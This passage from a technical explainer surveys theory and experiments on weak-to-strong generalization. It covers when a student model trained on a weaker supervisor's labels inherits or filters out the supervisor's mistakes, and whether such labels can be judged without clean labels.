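In the first situation, the student filters out 4 units of the supervisor's error, which more than makes up for the 2 it misses itself. In the second, it filters out only 1 and ends up worse than its supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student misses 2, the student's error could be anything from 2 to 7.

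Many training methods do not simply project. Some shrink the student's predictions towards zero, for example. For any student whose output is a linear function of its labels, Li and Cai give the exact error as

student's error = B + avg[T(e)²] − 2 × avg[T(e) × b]

Here e represents the supervisor's mistakes, and T(e) is what remains of them after the student's training. The shortfall b is the difference between the target and what the student would learn from correct labels, and B is the average of b². The first term is therefore the student's error with correct labels, and the second is the size of the inherited mistakes. The third measures how much the inherited mistakes cancel the student's shortfall.

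The third term always vanishes for a student that projects, but it can matter a lot for other students. Suppose the correct score is 1 and the student's training halves every label. With correct labels, the student predicts 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. If the supervisor wrongly gives a score of 2, the student predicts 1 and has no error. In such cases, wrong labels can produce a better student than correct ones, so the strong ceiling is not an upper bound on the student's performance.

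A trainer who has several supervisors must decide how much weight to give each. The obvious choice is to make the combined labels as accurate as possible, and Li and Cai prove that this can be arbitrarily bad for the student. Their construction uses two supervisors with unrelated mistakes. With some numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| | Mistakes the student inherits | Mistakes it filters out | Total error |
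|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor C | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |
| Supervisor D | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The most accurate mixture gives D 99% of the weight, and the student then inherits an error of about 0.98. The best mixture for the student gives C 99% of the weight, which reduces the inherited error to about 0.01. More extreme numbers can make the ratio between these two errors arbitrarily large. However, no weighted average of C and D can leave the student with a larger inherited error than D alone, which gives an error of 1.

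A panel of supervisors can have a similar problem. Suppose two reviewers overlook the same kind of flaw and also make mistakes that are exact opposites. Averaging their scores cancels the opposite mistakes, so the panel is more accurate than either reviewer. But averaging doesn't reduce the shared mistake, so if the student would have filtered out the opposite mistakes anyway, the panel does not help it.

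Choosing the supervisor that the student improves on most is also unwise. A student that inherits an error of 10 and filters out 11 improves more than one that inherits 0.1 and filters out 1, but it is a far worse model.

Nobody knows how often accuracy is this misleading in practice. Li and Cai did not test real supervisors. In their simulations, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when the errors had more structure.

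### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

The misfit theorem does not cover yes/no labels or explain what makes a mistake hard for the student to fit. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) addresses both points. In its account, a mistake is hard to fit if similar examples have correct labels.

Each example has a neighbourhood of similar examples, such as paraphrases of the same film review. A student is robust on an example if it gives nearly all the neighbours the same answer as the example itself. Suppose a review has the wrong label but most of its paraphrases have the right one. If a robust student repeats the mistake on the review, it also gets nearly all the paraphrases wrong and so disagrees with many correct labels. It fits the labels better by getting the whole neighbourhood right.

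Expansion is the condition that there are enough such neighbours. Take two groups of examples, G and H. They satisfy expansion with constant c if, for every sufficiently large subset U of G,

share of H that neighbours U > c × (U's share of G)

For example, if U makes up half of G and c is 0.8, more than 40% of H must have a neighbour in U. The condition only has to hold for subsets that could be the right or wrong answers of a student of the given type.

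Lang and colleagues use expansion to explain two effects:

- **Pseudolabel correction** means that the student makes fewer errors than the labels it trained on.
- **Coverage expansion** means that the student also does well on examples that the supervisor did not label at all.

For pseudolabel correction, G contains the correctly labelled examples of a class and H the mislabelled ones. Let α be the share of labels that are wrong in the class, which must be below one half. If the student fits the labels well enough, then

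student's error ≤ (disagreement with the labels) + α × (1 − 1.5c) + (a penalty for non-robust examples)

Without expansion, the best available bound is the disagreement plus α, which can never be lower than the labels' own error rate, α. A large c makes the second term small or even negative, so the bound can fall below α. Coverage expansion has a similar bound, which requires the unlabelled examples to have enough neighbours among the labelled ones.

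The researchers tried this on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by looking at the same two words, but it then repeats every mistake and has no basis for classifying the reviews the rule left unlabelled.

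The student they tested was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. It could not fit the labels exactly. To estimate expansion, the researchers generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. On the reviews with a weak label, the worst results from five training runs were:

| True class | Wrong labels | Estimated expansion c | Bound on student's errors | Student's errors |
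|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected more than half of the errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the weak labels on positive ones. This is consistent with the bounds, which come from a tighter version of the formula above. Among reviews without a weak label, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, which is much better than guessing.

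This is encouraging evidence for the theory, but it comes from one dataset and one very simple supervisor. Computing c exactly is also intractable, so Lang and colleagues trained many classifiers and took the lowest value they saw. The true value may be lower.

The student inherits supervisor B's mistake from the previous section if the programs with the hidden flaw resemble only one another, because then none of them has a correctly labelled neighbour. Nearly all of supervisor A's scattered mistakes do have such neighbours.

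### What stops a student from copying its supervisor?

A large language model can fit almost any set of labels. If only limited capacity kept a student from inheriting its supervisor's errors, such a model should inherit nearly all of them. Several papers therefore look to the training process to explain why the student doesn't inherit some errors.

One candidate is regularization, which penalises complicated solutions. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty of λ times the squared size of the model's weights, which pulls the weights towards zero. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression. In that setting, if weak labels are very plentiful, the student's weights are the supervisor's weights divided by 1 + λ.

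To see why this can help, suppose the true weights have a total squared size of 1 and the supervisor has added unrelated noise of the same squared size, so its error is 1. A student with λ = 1 halves all the weights. This reduces the error from noise to 0.25, but shrinking the true weights adds an error of 0.25, so the total error falls to 0.5.

Moniri and Hassani prove that a ridge student can improve on its supervisor this way only if the supervisor's penalty was below the optimum. In that case, if the student has more weak labels than dimensions, any sufficiently small student penalty produces an improvement. With fewer labels than dimensions, the student's penalty has to lie within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works. This mechanism mostly corrects for the supervisor's bad training, and the student does not need to be a stronger model.

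A student can beat even an optimally trained supervisor if its penalty suits the task better. For example, the student might penalise directions that are probably irrelevant more than directions that probably matter. Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining or a better architecture could give a student this kind of advantage, which is closer to what researchers hope for from weak-to-strong training.

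Early stopping ends training before the student has learned all of its supervisor's mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer. The supervisor is a narrow network trained perfectly on the truth, and the student is infinitely wide. The supervisor's function splits into components of different strengths ψ, and after training for time t the student has learned a share 1 − exp(−ψt) of each.

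If ψ is 1 for one component and 0.01 for another, then at t = 5 the student has learned over 99% of the first and about 5% of the second. By t = 500 it has learned over 99% of both, and with unlimited training it reproduces the supervisor exactly. Stopping at t = 5 would therefore be a good choice if the first component contained the target and the second contained the mistakes.

Even with early stopping, the student's error is never less than the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, for example, the student's is at least 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette find that stopping at the right time reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, if the target consists of a single type of component. If it consists of several types, the best time for one may be wrong for another. Some of their results rest on an approximation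 that they checked by simulation but did not prove.

Limiting the number of weak labels can have a similar effect. In the equal-capacity case from *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student and supervisor are both linear models with p dimensions, and the student is trained on m weak labels. If m is at least p, the labels determine the supervisor's function and the student copies it. With fewer labels, the student learns only the part of the function that lies in an m-dimensional subspace.

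That subspace is weighted towards directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If the target is easier to see in those directions and the supervisor's noise matters more in the others, the student loses more noise than signal. But it always loses some signal, so too few labels can leave it worse than the supervisor. Under some conditions, the student improves on the supervisor in two separate ranges of m but not in the range between them. If the student is a wider network than the supervisor, the filter is whichever is scarcer, the number of labels or the student's width.

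The classical result is that more labels help against random flips, but a trained supervisor repeats the same mistakes, so extra labels help the student learn those mistakes more exactly.

### Blind spots

These filters all work on mistakes that the supervisor adds to the truth. They are much less useful when the supervisor omits something it cannot represent.

Suppose a program's security score is a + b, where a and b are unrelated features, and the supervisor can detect only a, so its labels equal a. A student that can detect both features fits these labels perfectly by using a and ignoring b. Although the student could represent the true score, its misfit to the supervisor's labels is zero, and it inherits the supervisor's omission of b in full.

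*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this more generally for linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example at a time. It splits the student's error into three parts: a mismatch between the two models' features, noise from the supervisor's training, and noise from the student's own training. A stronger student can filter out much of the supervisor's noise. It then approaches the best function that the supervisor's features allow, so its performance is limited by what those features cannot represent. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise attributes the remaining gap between weakly supervised students and students trained on correct labels partly to inherited systematic mistakes and partly to relevant directions that the supervisor cannot represent.

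Students that can learn new features can sometimes exceed the ceiling. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a linear image classifier that supervises a small nonlinear network. Each image contains two patches with signals and one with noise. Some signals are easy to learn, like a dog's face, and others are hard, like its tail. No linear model can use the hard signals, so the supervisor is right only half the time on images without an easy signal.

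But many images contain both kinds of signal. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these mostly correctly, and the student can learn from them that the hard signal goes with the same label. The student can then classify images that have only the hard signal, even though the supervisor's labels for those images were no better than chance.

In the linear example, b contains information that a does not, so labels based on a cannot reveal it. The result differs for the images because the easy and hard signals point to the same answer. Images with both signals act much like the correctly labelled neighbours in Lang and colleagues' theory. They also have to be common enough, and Oh and colleagues assume that they far outnumber images with only hard signals.

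The amount of training also matters. Oh and colleagues prove that, when data is plentiful, the student can reach almost zero test error while still disagreeing with a noticeable share of the weak labels. In their experiments, training the student further until it fitted every label raised its error to nearly the supervisor's level. With less data, the student can fit every weak label and still generalise well, but only if the dataset is above a certain size.

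Pretraining can also keep the student from inheriting a blind spot. In a separate nonlinear model, Moniri and Hassani divide the target into an easy part specific to the task and a hard part shared by many tasks. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. A student that learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the weak labels and retain the hard part. This formalizes the idea that weak labels elicit knowledge instead of teaching it, and the student's success depends mostly on what it knew beforehand.

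### From linear models to language models

Most of these results assume that fine-tuning changes only a linear layer on top of a fixed representation. Wu and colleagues defend this simplification by citing evidence that fine-tuning a language model behaves approximately like linear regression on fixed features. But Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues got much better results when they updated the whole model than when they trained only a last layer. Linear theories therefore probably miss part of what makes weak-to-strong training work.

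The exact formula from Li and Cai also requires the student's training procedure to stay the same for every set of labels. If a trainer adjusts the amount of regularization or the stopping time to suit each supervisor, as is common, the formula no longer holds exactly.

Squared error also differs from the losses that language models usually train on, though this objection is less serious now that Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) have extended the misfit theorem to a wider class of losses. The difference between squared error and accuracy is larger, because small errors add to squared error but may not change a yes/no answer. If the correct score is 0.9 and the cutoff is 0.5, a student that inherits an error of −0.3 still answers correctly, but one that inherits −0.5 does not. Two students with similar squared errors can therefore have very different accuracy, and Wu and Sahai's simplified classifiers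 show how large the difference can be.

More basically, nobody can list the mistakes that a large language model can represent, so the formulas do not give numerical predictions for one. Their qualitative predictions are easier to check. Charikar and colleagues point out that, in the original experiments with GPT-4, students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. The prediction that too many weak labels can be harmful also has some support in language models. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism*, a large study of model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that adding more labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

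## Can anyone tell from the labels alone whether they are good enough?

A trainer has to know where the supervisor is wrong to work out which errors a student will inherit, and a trainer who knew that would have little need for weak labels. In practice, the trainer has only the weak labels, unlabelled examples, and any students they choose to train.

A quantity is identifiable if the available data determine it, so that no other value fits the data equally well. Suppose someone steps on a bathroom scale that may be off by an unknown amount, and it reads 72 kg. They could weigh 70 kg if the scale reads 2 kg too high, or 74 kg if it reads 2 kg too low. Their weight is not identifiable from this scale, no matter how many times they step on it.

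Weak labels have the same problem, because each label is the correct score plus the supervisor's error, and the trainer sees only the sum. If the correct score were higher and the error lower by the same amount, the label would not change. So in general, weak labels and unlabelled data cannot confirm the informativeness premise. Some hidden information might not matter, though, if the trainer would make the same decision either way.

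### Two worlds with the same labels

Li and Cai constructed an example in which the hidden information reverses the decision. Imagine that every program has three unrelated properties, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Two supervisors score the programs as follows:

- Supervisor 1: 2u + z + v
- Supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The student can represent u and z but not v. It learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The correct score is u/2 + v in the "plus" world and −u/2 − v in the "minus" world.

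Because the properties are unrelated, the average squared error is the sum of the squared differences in the coefficients. In the plus world, supervisor 1's score differs from the correct one by 1.5u + z, so its error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. Its student also misses v, which raises the error to 4.25. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
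| Its student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training on its labels | −1 | +3 |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student's error | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain from training on its labels | +3 | −1 |

The programs, the labels and the students' predictions are identical in the two worlds, so any method that uses only these will give the same answer in both. If it must give a yes-or-no answer on whether the student improves on supervisor 1, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

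Mixing the supervisors does not avoid the problem, because the best weight for supervisor 1 is 5/8 in the plus world and 3/8 in the minus world. The student's error is 2 with the right mixture and 3 with the mixture for the wrong world. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method can guarantee a lower one.

One could object that in each world of the example, one supervisor's scores are negatively correlated with the correct ones (supervisor 2's in the plus world, supervisor 1's in the minus world). A trainer who trusted both supervisors' scores to be positively correlated with the correct ones could rule out both worlds.

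Li and Cai have another example that avoids this objection. The correct score is u + v + 2z in the first world and u + v − 2z in the second. Supervisor 1 can see only u and supervisor 2 only v, and each gives the best possible scores for what it can see, which are u and v respectively. Both have an error of 5 in both worlds. The student can represent only multiples of u − v + 2z. Training it on supervisor 1's labels lowers the error by about 0.17 in the first world and raises it by 2.5 in the second. Knowing exactly how accurate each supervisor is would not help the trainer, because the accuracies are the same in both worlds.

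### The missing numbers

Very little information is missing in these examples. Let f be the target and q the part of the supervisor's labels that the student does not reproduce. For a student that learns the closest match it can represent,

gain = avg[q²] − 2 × avg[f × q]

The first term is the misfit from the previous section, which the trainer can measure. The second depends on the target's projection onto q, the part of the target in the direction of q, which shows whether the student discarded something true or a mistake. In the first example, q is v for supervisor 1, so the misfit is 1 in both worlds. In the plus world, the student discarded something true, so the average of f × v is 1 and the gain is 1 − 2 = −1. In the minus world, it discarded a mistake, so the average is −1 and the gain is 1 + 2 = 3.

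Choosing weights for the supervisors requires a different projection, onto the difference between the two students' predictions. That difference is 4u, so the trainer needs to know how the target varies with u. The trainer generally can't infer this from how the target varies with v.

Suppose the trainer knows that the student can represent the target exactly, which amounts to the first part of the informativeness premise. The second term is then zero, so the gain equals the misfit, as in the misfit theorem, and opposite gains are impossible. But this does not show that the labels are good enough. If the two possible targets are u/2 and −u/2, supervisor 1's student gains exactly 1 in both worlds, but the student's error is 3.25 in one and 7.25 in the other. With correct labels, the error would be 0 in both.

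### What clean labels add, and what they cost

A few clean labels, which the trainer knows to be correct, can supply the missing numbers. The trainer multiplies each clean label by the value of q for that data point and averages the products. In the first example a single exact label is enough, because f × v is always positive in the plus world (0.5 or 1.5) and negative in the minus world (−0.5 or −1.5).

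Clean labels are usually somewhat noisy even if they are right on average. Li and Cai prove that the number needed to tell whether a gain is positive or negative grows as

(noise / size of the gain)²

so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many labels. Asking about many supervisors at once can raise the number further. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of getting any answer wrong, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for anything from 2 to 256 supervisors if the questions about them were duplicates of one another. If the questions were unrelated, the number rose from 175 to 749.

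To choose weights for m supervisors, the trainer has to estimate at most m − 1 numbers. With n clean labels, the expected increase in the student's error, compared with the best weights, is at most

v² × (m − 1) / n

where v² is an upper limit on the average squared clean label. With five supervisors, v² = 1 and 100 clean labels, this is 0.04. The number of dimensions in the student's representation does not appear in the formula, so a large student needs no more clean labels for this purpose than a small one.

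A trainer with clean labels could also train the student on them directly. Li and Cai compare the options in a simplified setting with normally distributed data. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the target effectively has 100 dimensions, and the best mixture of five supervisors would leave an error of 0.1. With 200 clean labels, training on them alone gives an average error of at least 100/200 = 0.5, while using them to weight the supervisors gives about 0.12. With 2,000 clean labels, the minimum average error from training on them alone falls to 0.05, but the mixture's error can't fall below 0.1. Weak labels are therefore most valuable when clean ones are scarce.

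These results assume that the clean labels are a random sample, which can miss rare cases. If 1% of programs contain a certain flaw, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The supervisor's error rates may also change when the examples change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that when a language model judges the work of AI agents, its error rates on one agent do not generally hold for another. It recommends correcting for the errors only where the clean labels cover the new agent, and otherwise reporting a range of possible results.

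The most serious difficulty is that clean labels have to be right. If the experts who provide them share a blind spot, their labels identify only the target plus the blind spot, and the original ambiguity returns. Checking 100 short programs may take little effort, but even one clean label may be impossible to get for a million lines of code that no human can review.

### Can supervisors check one another?

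A trainer with several supervisors can also estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records without knowing the patients' true responses. In 2016, Ratner and colleagues used the same idea to combine simple labelling rules into training data for machine learning.

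Suppose three raters answer yes/no questions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so raters 1 and 2 agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Define a rater's edge as 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The edges here are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For independent raters, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of their edges:

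| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

To find rater 1's edge, multiply the two entries in the last column that involve rater 1, divide by the one that does not, and take the square root:

√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

An edge of 0.8 means an accuracy of 0.9, which matches the rater's true accuracy. The same steps, which don't use any correct answers, give accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other raters.

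The method needs at least three raters. With two, the trainer has one equation and two unknown accuracies, so an agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 as well as 0.98 and 0.75. *InstanT* (2023) includes a proof, credited to Liu and colleagues, that two noisy labels per example are also too few when error rates vary between examples, and that three are enough. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) obtains a similar result by dividing a larger set of labellers into three groups. The trainer must also assume that the raters are better than chance, since accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

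#### When raters share their mistakes

Now suppose that rater A has an accuracy of 0.9, while B and C have an accuracy of 0.7 and are copies of each other. B and C always agree, so 2 × agreement − 1 is 1 for that pair. For A with either copy it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The formula gives

- A's edge: √(0.32 × 0.32 / 1) = 0.32, an accuracy of 0.66
- B's edge: √(0.32 × 1 / 0.32) = 1, an accuracy of 1
- C's edge: the same as B's

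It scores the copies as perfect and A, the best rater, as the worst. A trainer who weighted the raters by these scores would follow the copies and get labels that are 70% accurate, although A's labels alone are 90% accurate.

When yes and no are equally common, the same answers would appear with the same frequencies if B and C really were perfect and A were right 66% of the time. A better formula therefore would not fix the wrong estimates, and more data would only make them more precise.

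The formula rates both B and C above A once B and C agree more than 66% of the time, so they do not have to be exact copies. If they made independent mistakes, they would agree 58% of the time.

With more raters, a trainer can sometimes notice that one pair agrees suspiciously often. But Li and Cai prove that disagreements show only how the raters' errors differ from one another, not the error they all share. If every rater's score were 2 points too high, the differences between their scores would stay the same.

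The same is true of a shared misunderstanding. Suppose three reviewers all judge whether a program looks unsafe instead of whether it is unsafe, and differ only because they make independent mistakes in applying that criterion. The formula then correctly estimates how well each reviewer applies it, but nothing in the calculation shows that it is the wrong criterion.

Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automatic judge made correlated errors.

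Agreement is still useful evidence. Medical researchers often evaluate several imperfect tests without a perfect one to compare them with. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independent errors biased the estimates, but still worked much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Researchers can also model correlated errors, but they then have more unknowns to estimate from the same data, and the result depends on their assumptions about which tests are correlated and how.

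Disagreement can prove that labels are bad. If two raters give different answers to 38% of yes/no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 19%. Perfect agreement can't prove that labels are good, because both raters could be wrong on the same questions. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning by working out every evaluation of a group of judges that is logically consistent with their responses, whether their errors are independent or correlated.

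Even correct estimates of accuracy would not establish how useful the labels are to a student. Lang and colleagues cite evidence that most methods for combining rules do no better than a simple majority vote once a student has been trained on the combined labels. They also criticise the assumption, in Ratner and colleagues' guarantee for the student, that the label already contains everything the example reveals about the true answer. If it did, training a student on the examples could not improve on the labels.

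Li and Cai use a version of the independence assumption that does concern the student: each supervisor's errors must be unrelated to the predictions of students trained by the other supervisors. With at least three supervisors, the trainer can then find the best weights from unlabelled data and one other number, the overall scale of the target. The number of clean labels needed no longer depends on the number of supervisors. But this assumption does not follow from the ordinary one, that supervisors' errors are unrelated to one another, and the trainer cannot verify it from unlabelled data. Even if it holds, the trainer cannot tell from it whether a student will improve on its supervisor.

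### Knowing how the supervisor was trained

If the labels do not contain the missing information, it has to come from an assumption, such as one about how the supervisors learned. Suppose each supervisor learned from the true target by least squares, using a known set of features. Its labels are then exactly the part of the target that those features can express. The trainer lacks only the part that none of the supervisors can express.

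Li and Cai work out when this is enough. If none of the students' predictions extend into the hidden part, the trainer can calculate every gain. If they all extend into it by the same amount, the trainer can find the best weights but not the gains. If they extend into it by different amounts, the trainer can find neither. This caused the failure in the example where the supervisors saw only u and v. The hidden property was z, and the student's only available blend included z.

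A stronger student will usually have features that its supervisors lack, so its predictions will probably extend into the hidden part. The approach also requires an exact description of the supervisor's training. An experimenter may have one for a small linear model, but nobody has one for a human reviewer, and Li and Cai count language models among the systems whose training rules are unknown.

A trainer may instead be able to put an upper limit on the size of the unknown part, though not from unlabelled data. In the first two-worlds example, if the part of the target that the student cannot represent has a typical size of at most r, the gain from supervisor 1 lies between 1 − 2r and 1 + 2r. If r is 0.3, the gain is between 0.4 and 1.6, so the student must improve on its supervisor. If r is 1, the gain is between −1 and 3, so the student could do better or worse than its supervisor.

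### Assuming that the student already knows the answer

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, make an assumption about the student instead. They model a pretrained language model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, each with its own way of answering questions. The target is one of these concepts. The supervisor demonstrates it badly, with either random noise or a consistent bias.

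They first prove an impossibility result for plain fine-tuning. It applies to a student that fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength η holds it close to the original model. If the supervisor is biased, then

student's error ≥ (1/(1 + η))² × (supervisor's squared bias) + (η/(1 + η))² × (original model's squared bias)

plus a further term that is never negative. In effect, the student averages two models that are both wrong. If each has a squared bias of 0.5 and η is 1, the student's error is at least 0.25, however many weak labels it sees. This could still be an improvement on both models, so the result does not rule out weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense. It shows that this method cannot reach the target. The student in the model is flexible enough to copy its supervisor, so it does not filter out the bias as the students in the misfit theorem do.

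A convex-hull condition avoids this problem. The convex hull of the student's concepts is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the target lies in this set, the trainer can replace the weak labels with the closest answers in the set, which removes any error that points outside it. The labels then only have to show which of the student's concepts is wanted, even if they don't describe the target accurately.

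Nobody can list a language model's concepts, so Somerstep and colleagues approximate this step with a prompt. They show the strong model some weakly labelled examples, ask it to answer the remaining questions, and train it on those answers. In their theoretical model, the chance of choosing the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. If the supervisor's biased version of the concept overlaps half as much with the true one, the strong model needs about four times as many examples.

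One of their experiments taught models to talk like a pirate. When they asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne. GPT-3.5 had seen other weak examples in its prompt, and it kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman. The researchers then compared three ways of training GPT-4o-mini with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor. GPT-4o rated the results out of 10 on questions that test truthfulness:

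| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined answers | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Weak labels passed on through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak labels alongside the strong model's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Only the refined answers did well on both. On mathematics problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 directly on weak labels often made it worse, while fine-tuning it on refined answers improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined answers.

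The pirate task is an easy case for the theory, because the style is obvious in nearly every weak answer and is unrelated to whether the facts are right. A supervisor's errors about safety could look much more like a wrong concept. The theory excludes this by assuming that the supervisor's biased version of the correct concept has no overlap with any of the wrong ones. An extension to a more realistic model of text needs a similar condition, and the researchers note that inference can fail if the weak labels look as though they came from another concept. The result shows how useful the informativeness premise is when it holds, but it doesn't give the trainer a way to test the premise.

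### Limiting how much the labels count

A Bayesian proposal from 2025 addresses the risk that a student will eventually learn to imitate its supervisor. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats each label as a fact and discards every hypothesis inconsistent with it. A softer update only raises the odds that the label is right. For example, doubling the odds from 2:1 to 4:1 raises the probability from 67% to 80%.

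Soft updates alone only delay imitation. Suppose a student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the true criterion over the rule "answer as the supervisor would", and each supervisor mistake doubles the odds of the imitation rule. After ten mistakes, the imitation rule is more probable.

The proposal therefore also limits the labels' total influence by giving each new label less weight. If the first mistake multiplies the odds by 2, the next by √2, the next by the square root of that, and so on, their combined effect never exceeds a factor of 4. The true criterion then stays ahead by at least 250 to 1, even with unlimited labels.

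This limit would prevent a large number of weak labels from overriding what the student already knows. But the trainer has to decide how much evidence the supervisor is worth in total, and can't learn that from the labels. If the limit is too low, even good labels can't correct a student that starts with the wrong beliefs. The proposal is still a sketch and lacks a precise way to measure how much a label influences a real model.

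Medical statisticians use outside information in a similar way. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses prior information about the accuracy of the standard test to make models usable when they have too many unknowns for the data to identify. That information can come from earlier studies, but a supervisor of superhuman AI would have no comparable track record.

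### Conditions that data can check

Some conditions for weak-to-strong generalization are testable. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion, the condition that mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The estimate requires fewer examples when the set of classifiers the student could learn is simpler.

For example, a sample might contain 800 correctly labelled film reviews and 200 mislabelled ones, and a trained classifier might get 400 of the 800 right, a share of 0.5. The check then generates a paraphrase with a correct weak label for each of the 200 mislabelled reviews. If the classifier gets 80 of these paraphrases right, a share of 0.4, the estimate of expansion is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The final figure is the lowest estimate over many classifiers.

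That figure may be too high, because the search can miss the worst classifier. But the estimate for any one classifier tends to be too low, because each paraphrase reveals only one of a review's neighbours.

The check also requires the true labels, because the researchers must know which reviews the supervisor got wrong. A trainer who has those labels could measure the student's accuracy directly. Lang and colleagues offer the check as evidence that expansion occurs in real data and goes together with error correction, not as a tool for training.

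It could still support a cautious inference from tasks with known answers to similar tasks without them. If a supervisor's mistakes on short programs nearly always have correctly labelled neighbours, the same might be true of somewhat longer programs. The trainer would have to assume that the pattern of mistakes stays the same and that neighbours share a true answer. The second assumption is safer for film reviews, where paraphrasing rarely changes whether a review is positive, than for programs, where a small edit can turn safe code into unsafe code.

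## What happens when the supervisor relies on a misleading cue?

Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most of camels show deserts. In a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a neural network trained on such photographs does well by labeling every green landscape a cow and every beige one a camel. The link between animal and background is a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the training data but that we shouldn't expect to hold in the same way later.

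In weak-to-strong training, it may be the supervisor that goes by the background. Suppose such a supervisor labels 1,000 photographs from one of two sets:

| Photographs | Typical set | Balanced set | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 250 | Cow |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 250 | Camel |
| Camel on sand | 450 | 250 | Camel |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 250 | Cow |

In the typical set, the supervisor labels 90% of the cows "cow", so a student that recognises animals, ignores backgrounds and follows the majority label classifies every photograph correctly. In the balanced set, the supervisor labels half the cows "cow" and half "camel", so the same student learns nothing. More photographs of cows on sand would help if the labels were correct, but with this supervisor's labels they remove the information the student needs.

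A student that detects both the animal and the background can fit every label in either set by using the background alone, in which case it inherits all of the supervisor's bias.

### Two shares that should match

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a less extreme supervisor, which has learned mostly the right rule but applies it differently to typical and unusual examples. They call the unusual examples the minority group and track its share in two places:

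- ℓ is the minority share in the correctly labelled data that trained the supervisor.
- u is the minority share in the data that the supervisor labels for the student.

In Liu and colleagues' model, the correct score depends only on a core feature, such as the animal's appearance. A group feature indicates whether the background is typical. The supervisor's representation contains the core feature and its products with several background features, so the supervisor can give a hump more weight in some scenes than in others. The student's representation has the same form but needs no more background features than the supervisor's, and usually fewer. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that learned about natural habitats in pretraining can represent a typical scene more simply.

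Both models could express the correct rule exactly by ignoring the products. The supervisor makes mistakes only because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels.

The formulas are simplest when the two models describe backgrounds in completely unrelated ways and the student has unlimited weak labels:

supervisor's error = c × [k + D × (t − ℓ)²]

student's error = c × [1 + D × (u − ℓ)²]

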